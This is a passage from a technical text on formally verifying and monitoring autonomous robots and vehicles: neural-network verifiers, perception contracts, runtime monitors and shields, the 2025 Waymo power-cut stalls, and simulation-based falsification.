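If a robot keeps learning while it operates, engineers have to decide which parts of the guarantee each update affects. Some proofs hold after any update. For example, the ground-robot theorem still covers a learning program as long as the program brakes whenever the "safe" condition fails.

A new estimate of the slip rate changes the model, so engineers have to rerun the worst-case calculation. If the estimate comes from a confidence sequence, the robot can update it after every step without weakening the guarantee. A new policy usually needs new calibration data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a conformal bound is valid only for the policy that produced its data, and adds a correction for each update. A retrained prediction network also needs a new bound. Engineers can't reuse the old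 calibration recordings if the network has trained on them, because its errors will probably be smaller on those encounters than on new ones.

Russell and colleagues add that someone still has to prove that the code correctly implements the learning algorithm. They also describe a harder case, in which a system repeatedly rewrites itself and each version might try to prove that its successor is trustworthy. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system has no straightforward way to establish that another system like itself is reliable. A robot that only updates its slip rates doesn't face this difficulty, because the program that checks its plans stays the same.

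Learning also requires trying actions whose results are uncertain. Kueffner and colleagues let their algorithm visit unsafe states, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot on a pavement. Safe exploration restricts a system to actions it can already show to be acceptably safe. One way to do this is with a shield, a program that blocks any action whose worst-case risk is above a limit. The robot starts with actions its designers have tested and is allowed more as its intervals narrow.

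The walking robot avoids the shortcut because 50 trial steps are too few, and it can get stuck doing so because it collects no more data there. By the exact interval, it would need about 200 steps without a slip, 150 more than it has made, to bring the upper limit down to that of the older route. A shield that limits the worst-case risk to that level would block those extra steps. Engineers would have to run the trials themselves, perhaps with the robot in a harness, or find evidence from similar surfaces and assume that it applies to the shortcut.

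## Verifying systems that see through neural networks

Anyone can tell when a walking robot slips, but it is harder to say what counts as an error by a network that detects pedestrians in camera images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, and, as with the delivery robot's camera, there is no known rule for telling from those numbers whether a pedestrian is present. Engineers instead use images that people have labelled, but they then have the right answer only for those images.

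The right answer also depends on what the network is for. Wing gives the example of a car with a dent in its side. A network that detects cars on the road should ignore the dent, but one that inspects new cars in a factory should not.

### From a braking distance to a requirement on the network

Seshia and colleagues suggest writing a requirement for the whole vehicle. Engineers can then work backwards from it to a requirement for the neural network, as with automatic emergency braking.

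Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and starts braking 0.3 seconds after its camera takes an image in which the network detects an obstacle. The car travels 4.5 metres before it brakes and 18.75 metres while braking, so the camera has to take that image at least 23.25 metres from the obstacle. If obstacles are visible from 30 metres, the car has 6.75 metres to spare. At 20 images a second, the camera takes one every 0.75 metres, or nine in that distance. The network therefore has to detect the obstacle in at least one of those nine images.

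A car that brakes hard after a single detection can tolerate very few false alarms. If one image in 10,000 caused a false alarm, the car would brake hard for no reason about every eight minutes.

This calculation gives the network a measurable target and shows which errors matter. At this speed, for example, missing an obstacle 60 metres away does no harm. But engineers can only use labelled images to check whether the network meets the target.

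### Local robustness

One property of a perception network needs no definition of a pedestrian. A network f is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image close to x:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is usually small, perhaps one or two levels of brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Even so, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3³⁰⁷² nearby images if each value can move by at most one level, which is far too many to test. The property can also hold when the network's original answer is wrong.

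Network verifiers calculate bounds on a network's outputs that hold for every image near a given one. A typical network alternates between weighted sums and a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The verifier starts with the range of each pixel value and works forward layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the network answers "pedestrian" for every nearby image.

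Simple ranges are often too wide. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each output is between 0 and 1, so the ranges allow a sum of up to 2. The true maximum is 1, because the neurons are never both active. Better verifiers bound each neuron with a straight line. The first output is never above (x + 1)/2 and the second is never above (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the sum of the outputs is never above 1.

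If the lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. For instance, when x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰.

### From ACAS Xu to millions of parameters

In 2017, the developers of an early verifier called Reluplex tried it on ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. ACAS Xu has 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise the aircraft which way to turn. Each network takes five inputs, such as the intruder's distance and speed, so engineers could state the desired properties in ordinary terms. One property requires the network to advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

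*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how today's tools perform on 186 combinations of these networks and properties. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of under two minutes for each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

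The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including these:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Changes or properties | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turn advice | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
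| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Every value by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Very small camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every value by up to 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

VGG16 shows that a large network can be manageable if the question about it is narrow enough. The transformers are tiny by current standards but were harder to verify, because tight bounds are harder to calculate for their operations. No tool proved the required property for any of the traffic-sign problems. For most of them, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that the network classifies differently.

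These tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the competition's organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Under the rules, a claimed proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent. It had no incorrect answers in the main track, but no tool had to supply proofs that a separate program could check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

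Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although the network runs with rounding. Very close to the boundary between two answers, the running network may give a different answer from the one proved. This is another version of the 32-bit problem in Hoare-style proofs.

### Nearby images are not the images a camera will meet

The indoor classifiers in the table come closest to a robot's situation, because the changes represent movements of the camera. But Ladner and colleagues give a typical movement as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the delivery robot covers in about 7 millionths of a second.

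Weather and light change images much more than these proofs cover. If a cloud dims a scene by 10%, a pixel with a brightness of 200 falls by 20 levels, ten times a limit of 2. Raising ε to 20 would include the dimmed image, but also images in which every pixel changes independently by up to 20 levels. In some of these, a pedestrian in a dark coat has disappeared into the background, and the network should change its answer. Wing suggests proving robustness to meaningful changes instead, such as rotating or darkening the whole image.

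Demanding more robustness also tends to reduce accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, one network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 classified 84% correctly and was provably robust on 66%. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

A new location can be a bigger problem for a neural network than noise in its images. In its developers' tests, one traffic-sign network from the competition was 96% accurate on German signs, 88% on Belgian ones and 82% on Chinese ones, even though the tests counted only types of sign that also exist in Germany. No proof about images near the German test set would have revealed this distribution shift.

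Local robustness also concerns only one output at a time. Whether a wrong output causes an accident depends on the closed loop, in which a vehicle senses, decides and acts, and its action changes what it senses next.

### Treating perception as error

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses both estimates to steer.

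In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the neural network, TaxiNet, with a table of error rates in the proof. They divided the aircraft's positions into five bands and its headings into three, then used 11,108 labelled images to count how often each true band led to each estimate. When the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet's estimate was "straight" in 67.5% of images, "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%. A probabilistic model checker combined these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

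In the published model, when an aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller wrongly turns it about 39% of the time. In 27% of all cases it turns the aircraft right. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing further right, and the next decision has a 3.7% chance of turning it right again, past 35 degrees, which counts as failure. The chance of failure within two decisions is therefore about 1%. If the system rejects images that a simple check on the network flags as unreliable, and waits for one that passes, the chance falls to about 0.4%. The bands are so coarse that these figures are more useful for understanding how errors combine than for judging the safety of a real aircraft.

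Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. Their model also draws each error independently, so a wrong estimate is often followed by a right one. But low sun or a skid mark could mislead the network in twenty images in a row. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly solves this by analysing TaxiNet separately in different environmental conditions and combining the results.

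Verification can also allow for any error up to a fixed limit at any moment, including one that persists. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this to a taxiing controller and calculates every starting state from which the aircraft could leave the runway. In a widely used version of the taxiing problem, the steering angle in degrees is −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated distance from the centre line in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. If θ is always 5 degrees too high, the aircraft settles about 3 metres to one side of the line, and an error that changes at the worst moments can push it further away.

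Engineers can also use the analysis to improve the controller. One that reacts too strongly to position (p) overcorrects when the position estimate is wrong, and one that reacts too strongly to heading (θ) can drift off course when the heading estimate is wrong. But engineers still have to choose the limit on the estimation error. As they raise it to cover more errors in their data, the set of unsafe starting states grows, and covering a single image with a very large error may make the whole runway count as unsafe.

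### Generating the images

A table of errors does not show what caused them. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) kept the controller network in the proof and replaced only the camera. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The generator and controller together form one network that takes four numbers as input instead of an image.

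Katz and colleagues then divided the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angles that the generated images could cause, and used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every image the generator can produce.

To make this possible, they greatly simplified the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that they reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also trained the generator on 10,000 images from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. To see how much the generator might have left out, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image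 it could generate. This can reveal training images that the generator fails to reproduce closely, but not views that are missing from the training images.

Tools have improved since then. In the 2026 competition, nine of them settled all 60 problems based on a taxiing generator and controller of this kind. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a better generator. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting, so a guarantee can refer to a range of lighting conditions instead of a range of numbers with no physical meaning. The guarantee also covers lasting glare, if the generator can represent glare, because the inputs may take any value in their range at every step. On taxiing images it had never processed, a version of the generator with 50,000 parameters was more accurate than an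 earlier generator with 2.76 million.

One study tested its verification method on emergency braking, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. It divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and checked whether the car always stops before reaching a stationary obstacle.

| | Greyscale, earlier method | Greyscale, new method | Colour, new method |
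|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a crash | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided cells | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| Hours on a graphics processor | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The network does not cause most of the crashes. At the model's maximum deceleration of 7.93 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle from nearly a third of the starting states even if it braked fully from the start. Nearly all of the undecided colour cells were ones the new method had not yet analysed.

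The colour results are for a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. The original network's distance estimates were off by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 for the simpler one. But in 10 hours of computing, the method proved 10 cells safe with the original network and 120 with the simpler one. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can prove more about.

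Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator to a real camera. They trained and tested it on simulated images. If the car's camera captures an image the generator can't produce, such as one taken through a raindrop on the lens, the proof doesn't cover what the car will do.

### Contracts on perception

A perception contract gives a set of acceptable estimates for each true state of the system. Engineers can then prove that the system stays safe whenever every estimate is acceptable, without reasoning about the images. They must also establish that the real network produces only acceptable estimates in the conditions where they plan to use it.

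For the car with emergency brakes, a contract might require that within 40 metres of an obstacle, the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres. The car brakes as soon as the estimate is 26 metres or less. This allows 23.25 metres for stopping, 2 for the error and 0.75 for the distance the car travels between images, so the car always stops in time if the contract holds. This arithmetic is the whole proof, and it applies to any network that meets the contract, so only the tests have to be repeated when the network is retrained.

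*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to work out which states and environmental conditions the contract can cover. It can also identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. Operators could then avoid landing by camera in those conditions.

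The weak point is whether the network meets its contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states that perception and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof of this, so researchers check it on data. Conformal prediction can quantify how often the contract holds, but only for conditions like those in the data. The 2026 paper's method also uses contracts during operation to work out which true states are possible given each estimate, then chooses an action for the riskiest of them. This makes the system more cautious when the camera is less informative, but the method still relies on the network meeting its contract.

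Most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed treat a neural network as part of a general model and state no assumptions about the network itself, so when a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. A contract would state those assumptions. Investigators who can reconstruct the true distance to an obstacle could then check whether the network's estimate was acceptable.

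### When someone manipulates the sensors

The errors discussed so far come from weather, unfamiliar places and the network's own limits, but someone may also cause errors on purpose. Wing cites an experiment in which graffiti on a stop sign made a classifier mislabel it. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of small image disturbances capable of steering the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

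Average error rates are least informative when an attacker chooses the images. A network that fails on one ordinary image in a million could fail every time if someone finds such an image and can reproduce it. In the TaxiNet data, none of the 2,101 images taken while the aircraft was heading left led to an estimate of "right". This is good evidence that the mistake is rare on ordinary taxiways, but it doesn't show that an attacker couldn't cause it.

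A proof that covers everything within a bound also covers attacks within that bound, just as seL4's proof covers malicious programs. A locally robust network gives the same answer for every change smaller than ε, whether noise or a person caused it, but graffiti on a sign changes some pixels by far more than ε. A proof based on a contract still holds under an attack that leaves every estimate acceptable, but tests on ordinary images can't show that an attack will leave them acceptable. A generator trained on ordinary images may be unable to produce an image of the sign with graffiti.

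Engineers therefore need other reasons to believe that an attacker can't exceed the bound. They can add a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as radar alongside a camera, so that an attacker has to fool both sensors in consistent ways. They can also check the camera's results against a map of stop signs. Either way, the guarantee now depends on an assumption about what attackers can do, and attackers have a reason to try to break it.

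## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A second sensor can protect a system from attackers and help reveal that an assumption has failed for an ordinary reason, such as rain. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. If it doesn't, the system can switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop.

*Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives examples of monitors for an aircraft. The simplest check single sensors, such as whether the altitude is below zero or whether the barometer supplies between 9 and 11 readings a second. Others compare two sensors, such as a sonic altimeter and a barometer. The most elaborate monitors check the mission, such as whether the aircraft has strayed from its route more than ten times. A monitor mustn't run out of memory in flight, so Schwenger uses a language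 that rejects any check without a fixed memory limit. This makes some checks approximate. If the monitor counts barometer readings once a second, it can miss a burst of 14 readings split between two counts.

### A simple controller in reserve

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. In the version Schwenger describes, the simple controller is formally verified and shuts the system down in an orderly way.

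On the delivery robot, the complex controller might be a neural network that steers the robot between pedestrians, and the simple one might only brake. The rule has to switch to the simple controller while braking can still prevent a collision. At 1.5 metres per second on dry pavement, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop. If the rule runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres between checks, so the rule has to switch when a stationary obstacle is still 1.20 metres away. Switching at 2 metres, the limit of the robot's sensors, would also be safe, but the robot would then stop for everything it detected.

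With this design, engineers can prove that the robot stops in time without verifying the neural network. The proof still depends on the brakes and on the measured distance to the obstacle.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Engineers who write monitors by hand may check the wrong conditions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the conditions from a hybrid program that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe. The method checks whether the model has at least one run that leads from one measurement to the next. In the notation introduced earlier, this is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), where α is the model, x stands for the old values and x⁺ for the new ones.

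The prover works on this formula before anyone uses the system. It can't complete the proof without measurements, but it can remove the loops and differential equations until only arithmetic conditions on x and x⁺ remain. Those conditions are the monitor, and the system's computer only has to put the measured numbers into them.

Platzer illustrates this with a bouncing ball. The model says that the ball falls under gravity, g, and loses no speed when it bounces. The proof shows that it never rises above the height it fell from. If x is the ball's height and v its upward speed, the monitor is:

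2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  ((x⁺ > 0 ∧ v⁺ ≤ v) ∨ (x⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ −v))

The equation requires the change in speed to match the change in height. Under the other conditions, the ball is never below the ground, its upward speed can't increase while it is in the air, and it may have reversed direction if it is on the ground.

Suppose someone drops a ball from 1.25 metres, and g is 10 metres per second squared. The model predicts that the ball leaves the ground at 5 metres per second. Both sides of the equation are then −25, so the monitor's condition holds. A real ball might leave at 4 metres per second, which makes the right-hand side −16 and violates the condition. Platzer notes that a real ball violates it even with an allowance for measurement error, because the assumption of a perfect bounce is false.

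This violation is harmless, since a slower ball doesn't rise as high. The monitor checks whether the ball fits the model, and a ball can be safe without fitting it. Mitsch and Platzer advise revising a model whose monitor fails often. Here, engineers could let the modelled ball lose any share of its speed at each bounce. The modelled ball would still stay below its starting height, and a real ball would satisfy the new monitor, given some tolerance for air resistance and measurement error.

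The main theorem about these monitors is that if the system starts in a state the proof covers, and every pair of successive measurements satisfies the monitor, then the latest measured state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime. The original proof covers every run of the model, and the measurements show that the real run so far is one of them.

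Such a monitor can sometimes detect the effects of a variable that nobody thought of. The delivery robot's model includes a braking rate but has no variable for leaves. Leaves, spilt oil or a worn brake pad would all make the robot slow down less than the model allows, and the monitor would report a violation without identifying the cause. This only works for causes that change something the robot measures.

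The monitor also has to run correctly on a real computer. Mitsch and Platzer calculate with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact value, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used a chain of three theorem provers to turn verified models into executable controllers and monitors, which they tried on ordinary robot hardware.

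### Bad commands and bad surprises

Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres, already contains 99.5, and has a controller that sets the flow once a second. The proof permits an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, a monitor can reject that command before the valve moves and use a setting proven safe instead.

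Suppose the controller commands a permitted flow of 0.3 litres per second, but the valve sticks and lets in 1 litre per second. The next measurement doesn't match the model, so the monitor reports a violation, but the tank has already overflowed. As Platzer writes in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, there is "no source code for physics", so a monitor can only observe the result and compare it with the model.

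Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a third check, which looks one step ahead and allows for a limited error. If the real inflow may exceed the command by up to 0.2 litres per second, this check rejects any command above 0.3. The tank then can't overflow before the next measurement, unless the error is larger than 0.2, as it was with the stuck valve. They acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If the system exceeds that limit, the fallback can only reduce the harm.

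### Shielding a learned controller

A monitor that checks commands works the same way however the controller chose them, so it can also serve as a shield for a learned controller. A shield derived from a proof blocks actions that the verified model doesn't permit, whereas the shields described earlier block actions whose estimated risk is too high. For example, the ground robot needed 1.70 metres of clearance at 1 metre per second if people might approach at the same speed. If a learned controller tries to accelerate with only 1.5 metres, the shield makes the robot brake.

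The guarantee holds even if the controller has learned badly, although the robot may then spend most of its time braking. Platzer describes two ways of combining a shield with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Engineers can add the shield after training, which is simple, but the shield changes what happens, so the controller has to work in conditions it never practised in. They can also use the shield during training, so that the controller learns at once that an action was dangerous, without crashing first. In experiments, this made learning significantly faster. However, the controller may come to rely on the shield, and it can't learn about actions the shield forbids unless it also practises without one in a simulator.

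A shield can also allow for several models at once. It permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when its predictions turn out to be wrong. This method requires at least one of the models to be right. It is better suited to an unknown that stays the same, such as the weight of a parcel, than to one that can change while the system runs. For example, a robot that brakes well in the sun may rule out ice and then find some in the shade.

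### Detecting unfamiliar input

A shield relies on the perception component's output, and a neural network's output can be wrong for an image unlike any in its training data. Detectors of unfamiliar input are meant to flag such images. One common type measures how far the network's internal activity is from the activity that training images produce, and raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold.

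Engineers can control the rate of false alarms by setting the threshold on familiar images that the network hasn't trained on, much as they do in conformal prediction. But at 20 images a second, even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of familiar images raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

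A common remedy for false alarms is to react only if the problem appears in three consecutive readings, as Schwenger's monitor for conflicting speed sensors does. This would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 hours if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because consecutive images are nearly identical and an unusual shopfront may trigger a false alarm in all three. Waiting for the third image also delays the response by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres.

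The rate of missed detections is harder to establish, because it depends on which unfamiliar images the system will receive. A detector that catches 95% of foggy images in a test may catch a much smaller share of images taken through a cracked lens. Engineers can't measure how well it works in conditions they haven't thought of, which are the ones they most need it for. A detector can still be useful without a guarantee, as the simple image check in the TaxiNet study was.

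### Choosing what to monitor

The assumption in a proof is often stronger than necessary. The delivery robot's proof assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 1.5 metres per second each second, but with 2 metres of clear view, it could stop in time at only 0.66. A monitor with a threshold of 1.5 would raise an alarm on many surfaces where the robot is safe.

Seshia and colleagues want tools that derive assumptions about the environment. Ideally, these tools would find the weakest condition on the environment that still guarantees the system meets its specification and that the system can check with its own sensors. They would also state the condition in words, so that the system can explain to a human operator why it may not be able to meet its specification. Early work has done this in simple cases.

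The weakest condition may not be one the system can check. For the delivery robot, that condition concerns the grip of the pavement it is about to cross, which it can't measure yet. A condition it can check, such as the absence of visible water or leaves, might have to be stricter, so the robot would sometimes slow down for a wet surface with plenty of grip. Such a condition also relies on the assumption that a surface without visible water or leaves isn't slippery.

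### Trials in space robotics, under water and at sea

Some studies have combined monitors with other kinds of verification. Farrell and colleagues describe one about removing debris from orbit, in which a spacecraft with a camera and a robotic arm has to find a good place to grip an object and pull it closer without a collision. The researchers started with an existing system and wrote 20 requirements for it, covering, for example, the choice of grasping point and the force of the grip. They used the program verifier Dafny before operation and runtime monitors during operation.

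The monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. This is evidence that the monitors detect anticipated faults, but little evidence that they detect others. The physical tests also revealed a problem the researchers hadn't introduced. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation didn't fit the hardware's limitations.

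Another study concerned a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. It has no GPS, its communications are limited, and currents push it around. Its developers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar images, as well as parts of the closed loop, and used runtime monitoring. They also used online reachability, which repeatedly calculates, as the vehicle moves, where it could go next, and can account for uncertainty about the environment. The analysis can then use the worst case for the present conditions instead of the worst case for every sea, if the vehicle can estimate those conditions correctly.

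*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) deals with a vehicle that has already left its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. The example is a simulated autonomous ship among crewed vessels. Tests before deployment supply the probability of moving from one kind of traffic situation to another, or to a failure. During operation, the program updates these probabilities and uses a model checker to recalculate the risk. If the risk is too high, the program finds the most dangerous situation and changes the ship's control so that, in this example, the ship makes an emergency stop there instead of continuing. The program repeats this until the risk is acceptable or it has excluded four situations.

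The researchers randomly disturbed the probabilities to create 20 test cases. A fixed controller broke the requirements in all of them, and the adaptive one met them in 14. But the requirements were very loose. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to be below 99%, and that of a near-collision below 95%, so a ship with a 94% chance of a near-collision could count as a success. The model also assumes that a ship that stops stays where it is and can't fail afterwards, which may not be true in a busy shipping lane. The study is better evidence that a program can recalculate and adapt during operation than that the result is safe. Vázquez and colleagues also acknowledge that a system might not be able to detect that it has left its intended conditions.

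### Assumptions that nobody can observe

A monitor can only compare measurements with each other and with a model, so it misses some false assumptions. Suppose a robot's position sensor always reads 2 metres too far north, and the monitor checks that the change between two position readings matches the robot's speed. Both readings contain the same error, so it cancels out and the monitor detects no fault. Similarly, if the perception component misses a pedestrian, the measurements are consistent with an empty pavement and fit the model.

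In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend their method to quantities that the system can't measure exactly. Their monitors check whether any true values within the stated sensor and actuator errors could have produced the measurements. This removes many false alarms and preserves the guarantee, as long as the errors stay within their limits. Those limits are also an assumption, which the 2-metre error would break without the monitor detecting it.

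A different kind of sensor can reveal some of these errors. For example, an altimeter that uses sound can expose a faulty barometer. But converting air pressure to altitude requires the pressure at sea level, so a difference between the two altitudes doesn't show whether the barometer or the sea-level figure is wrong. No sensor measures whether a pedestrian intends to cross. Monitoring can therefore check only assumptions with measurable consequences, and engineers need other evidence for the rest.

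### Warnings that come too late

Conventional software can often suspend a faulty operation and try something else, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that a machine in the physical world can't go back in time. They prove that a suitable fallback keeps the system safe if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. The monitor reports a physical departure from the model only after it has happened. For such a departure, they prove only that the fallback would have kept the modelled system safe if it had started at the last measurement before the departure.

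A delivery robot braking on wet leaves shows why this matters. The robot detects an obstacle 2 metres away and starts to brake 0.2 seconds later. After another 0.1 seconds, the monitor has enough data to report that the robot is slowing by only 0.5 metres per second each second. The robot now needs 2.1 metres to stop, but the obstacle is 1.55 metres away. Its fallback is to brake, which won't help it stop sooner because it is already braking.

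An earlier test would solve this. If the robot brakes hard for a moment at the start of each street and finds poor grip, it only has to slow to 1.3 metres per second to be able to stop within 2 metres. A gentle test wouldn't be enough, since it would show only that the pavement can support gentle braking. The result also applies only to the stretch of pavement the robot tested.

A monitor can report slow changes, such as battery drain or brake wear, well before they become dangerous. The objection applies most strongly to sudden events close to the robot, for which engineers have to leave enough margin in advance, as in the proofs with fixed bounds.

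### When stopping is the hazard

A fallback also depends on assumptions. Braking works only if the tires grip the road, and stopping is safe only if the vehicle stops in a safe place. The aircraft in Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 example can't stop, so it flies in a circle, which is safe only if there is room and the other aircraft continues in a straight line. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines. If it loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands. It has to do this without GPS and without hitting the mine's walls or equipment, and in the worst case an accident could cause a fire or an explosion.

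A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested a fallback on a large scale. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the higher figure may be a count of stops instead of cars.

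Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and cars waited in the road for answers. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

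SFCTA reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Tow trucks, Waymo staff or emergency workers had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars.

Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it relies on a quick answer, which assumes that few cars will ask at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send about 17 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. If each asks every ten minutes, they send 100 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows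 by 30 a minute. A proof about one car at one junction wouldn't reveal this problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis also blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

A fallback is therefore most useful when its assumptions are unlikely to fail at the same time as those of the main system. The power cut made both sets of assumptions fail at once, because the dark traffic signals that caused problems for the cars also overloaded the people meant to help them. The nuclear inspection robot had a similar weakness in its shared laser sensor.

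Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces the number of requests but relies more on the cars' decisions. Waymo has also changed its staffing for major incidents. Stalled cars have still been a problem since then. KQED reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

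## Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers might have found the weakness in Waymo's fallback before the San Francisco power cut if they had simulated a city full of dark junctions with 70 remote operators on duty. But they would have had to think of that scene, or at least of a family of scenes that included it. Falsification is an automated search through such a family for a case where a system breaks its specification. It usually runs in a simulator so that crashes don't hurt anyone.

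*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes falsification as a black-box method, because the search only supplies inputs and observes the results. Falsification therefore works on neural networks far too large for a verifier. But a search can end without finding a failure that exists.

### Scoring a near miss

Falsification repeats a short cycle:

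1. Engineers describe a family of scenes with adjustable values, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how fast they walk.
2. The simulator runs one scene from the family.
3. A program scores how close the run came to breaking the specification.
4. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next scene, and the cycle returns to step 2.

For the specification "always keep at least 2 metres away", the score is the smallest distance in the run minus 2. Suppose the delivery robot passes a pedestrian in two simulated runs, and the simulator records the distance every half second:

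| Run | Distances (m) | Smallest (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 3.8, 2.9, 2.6, 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
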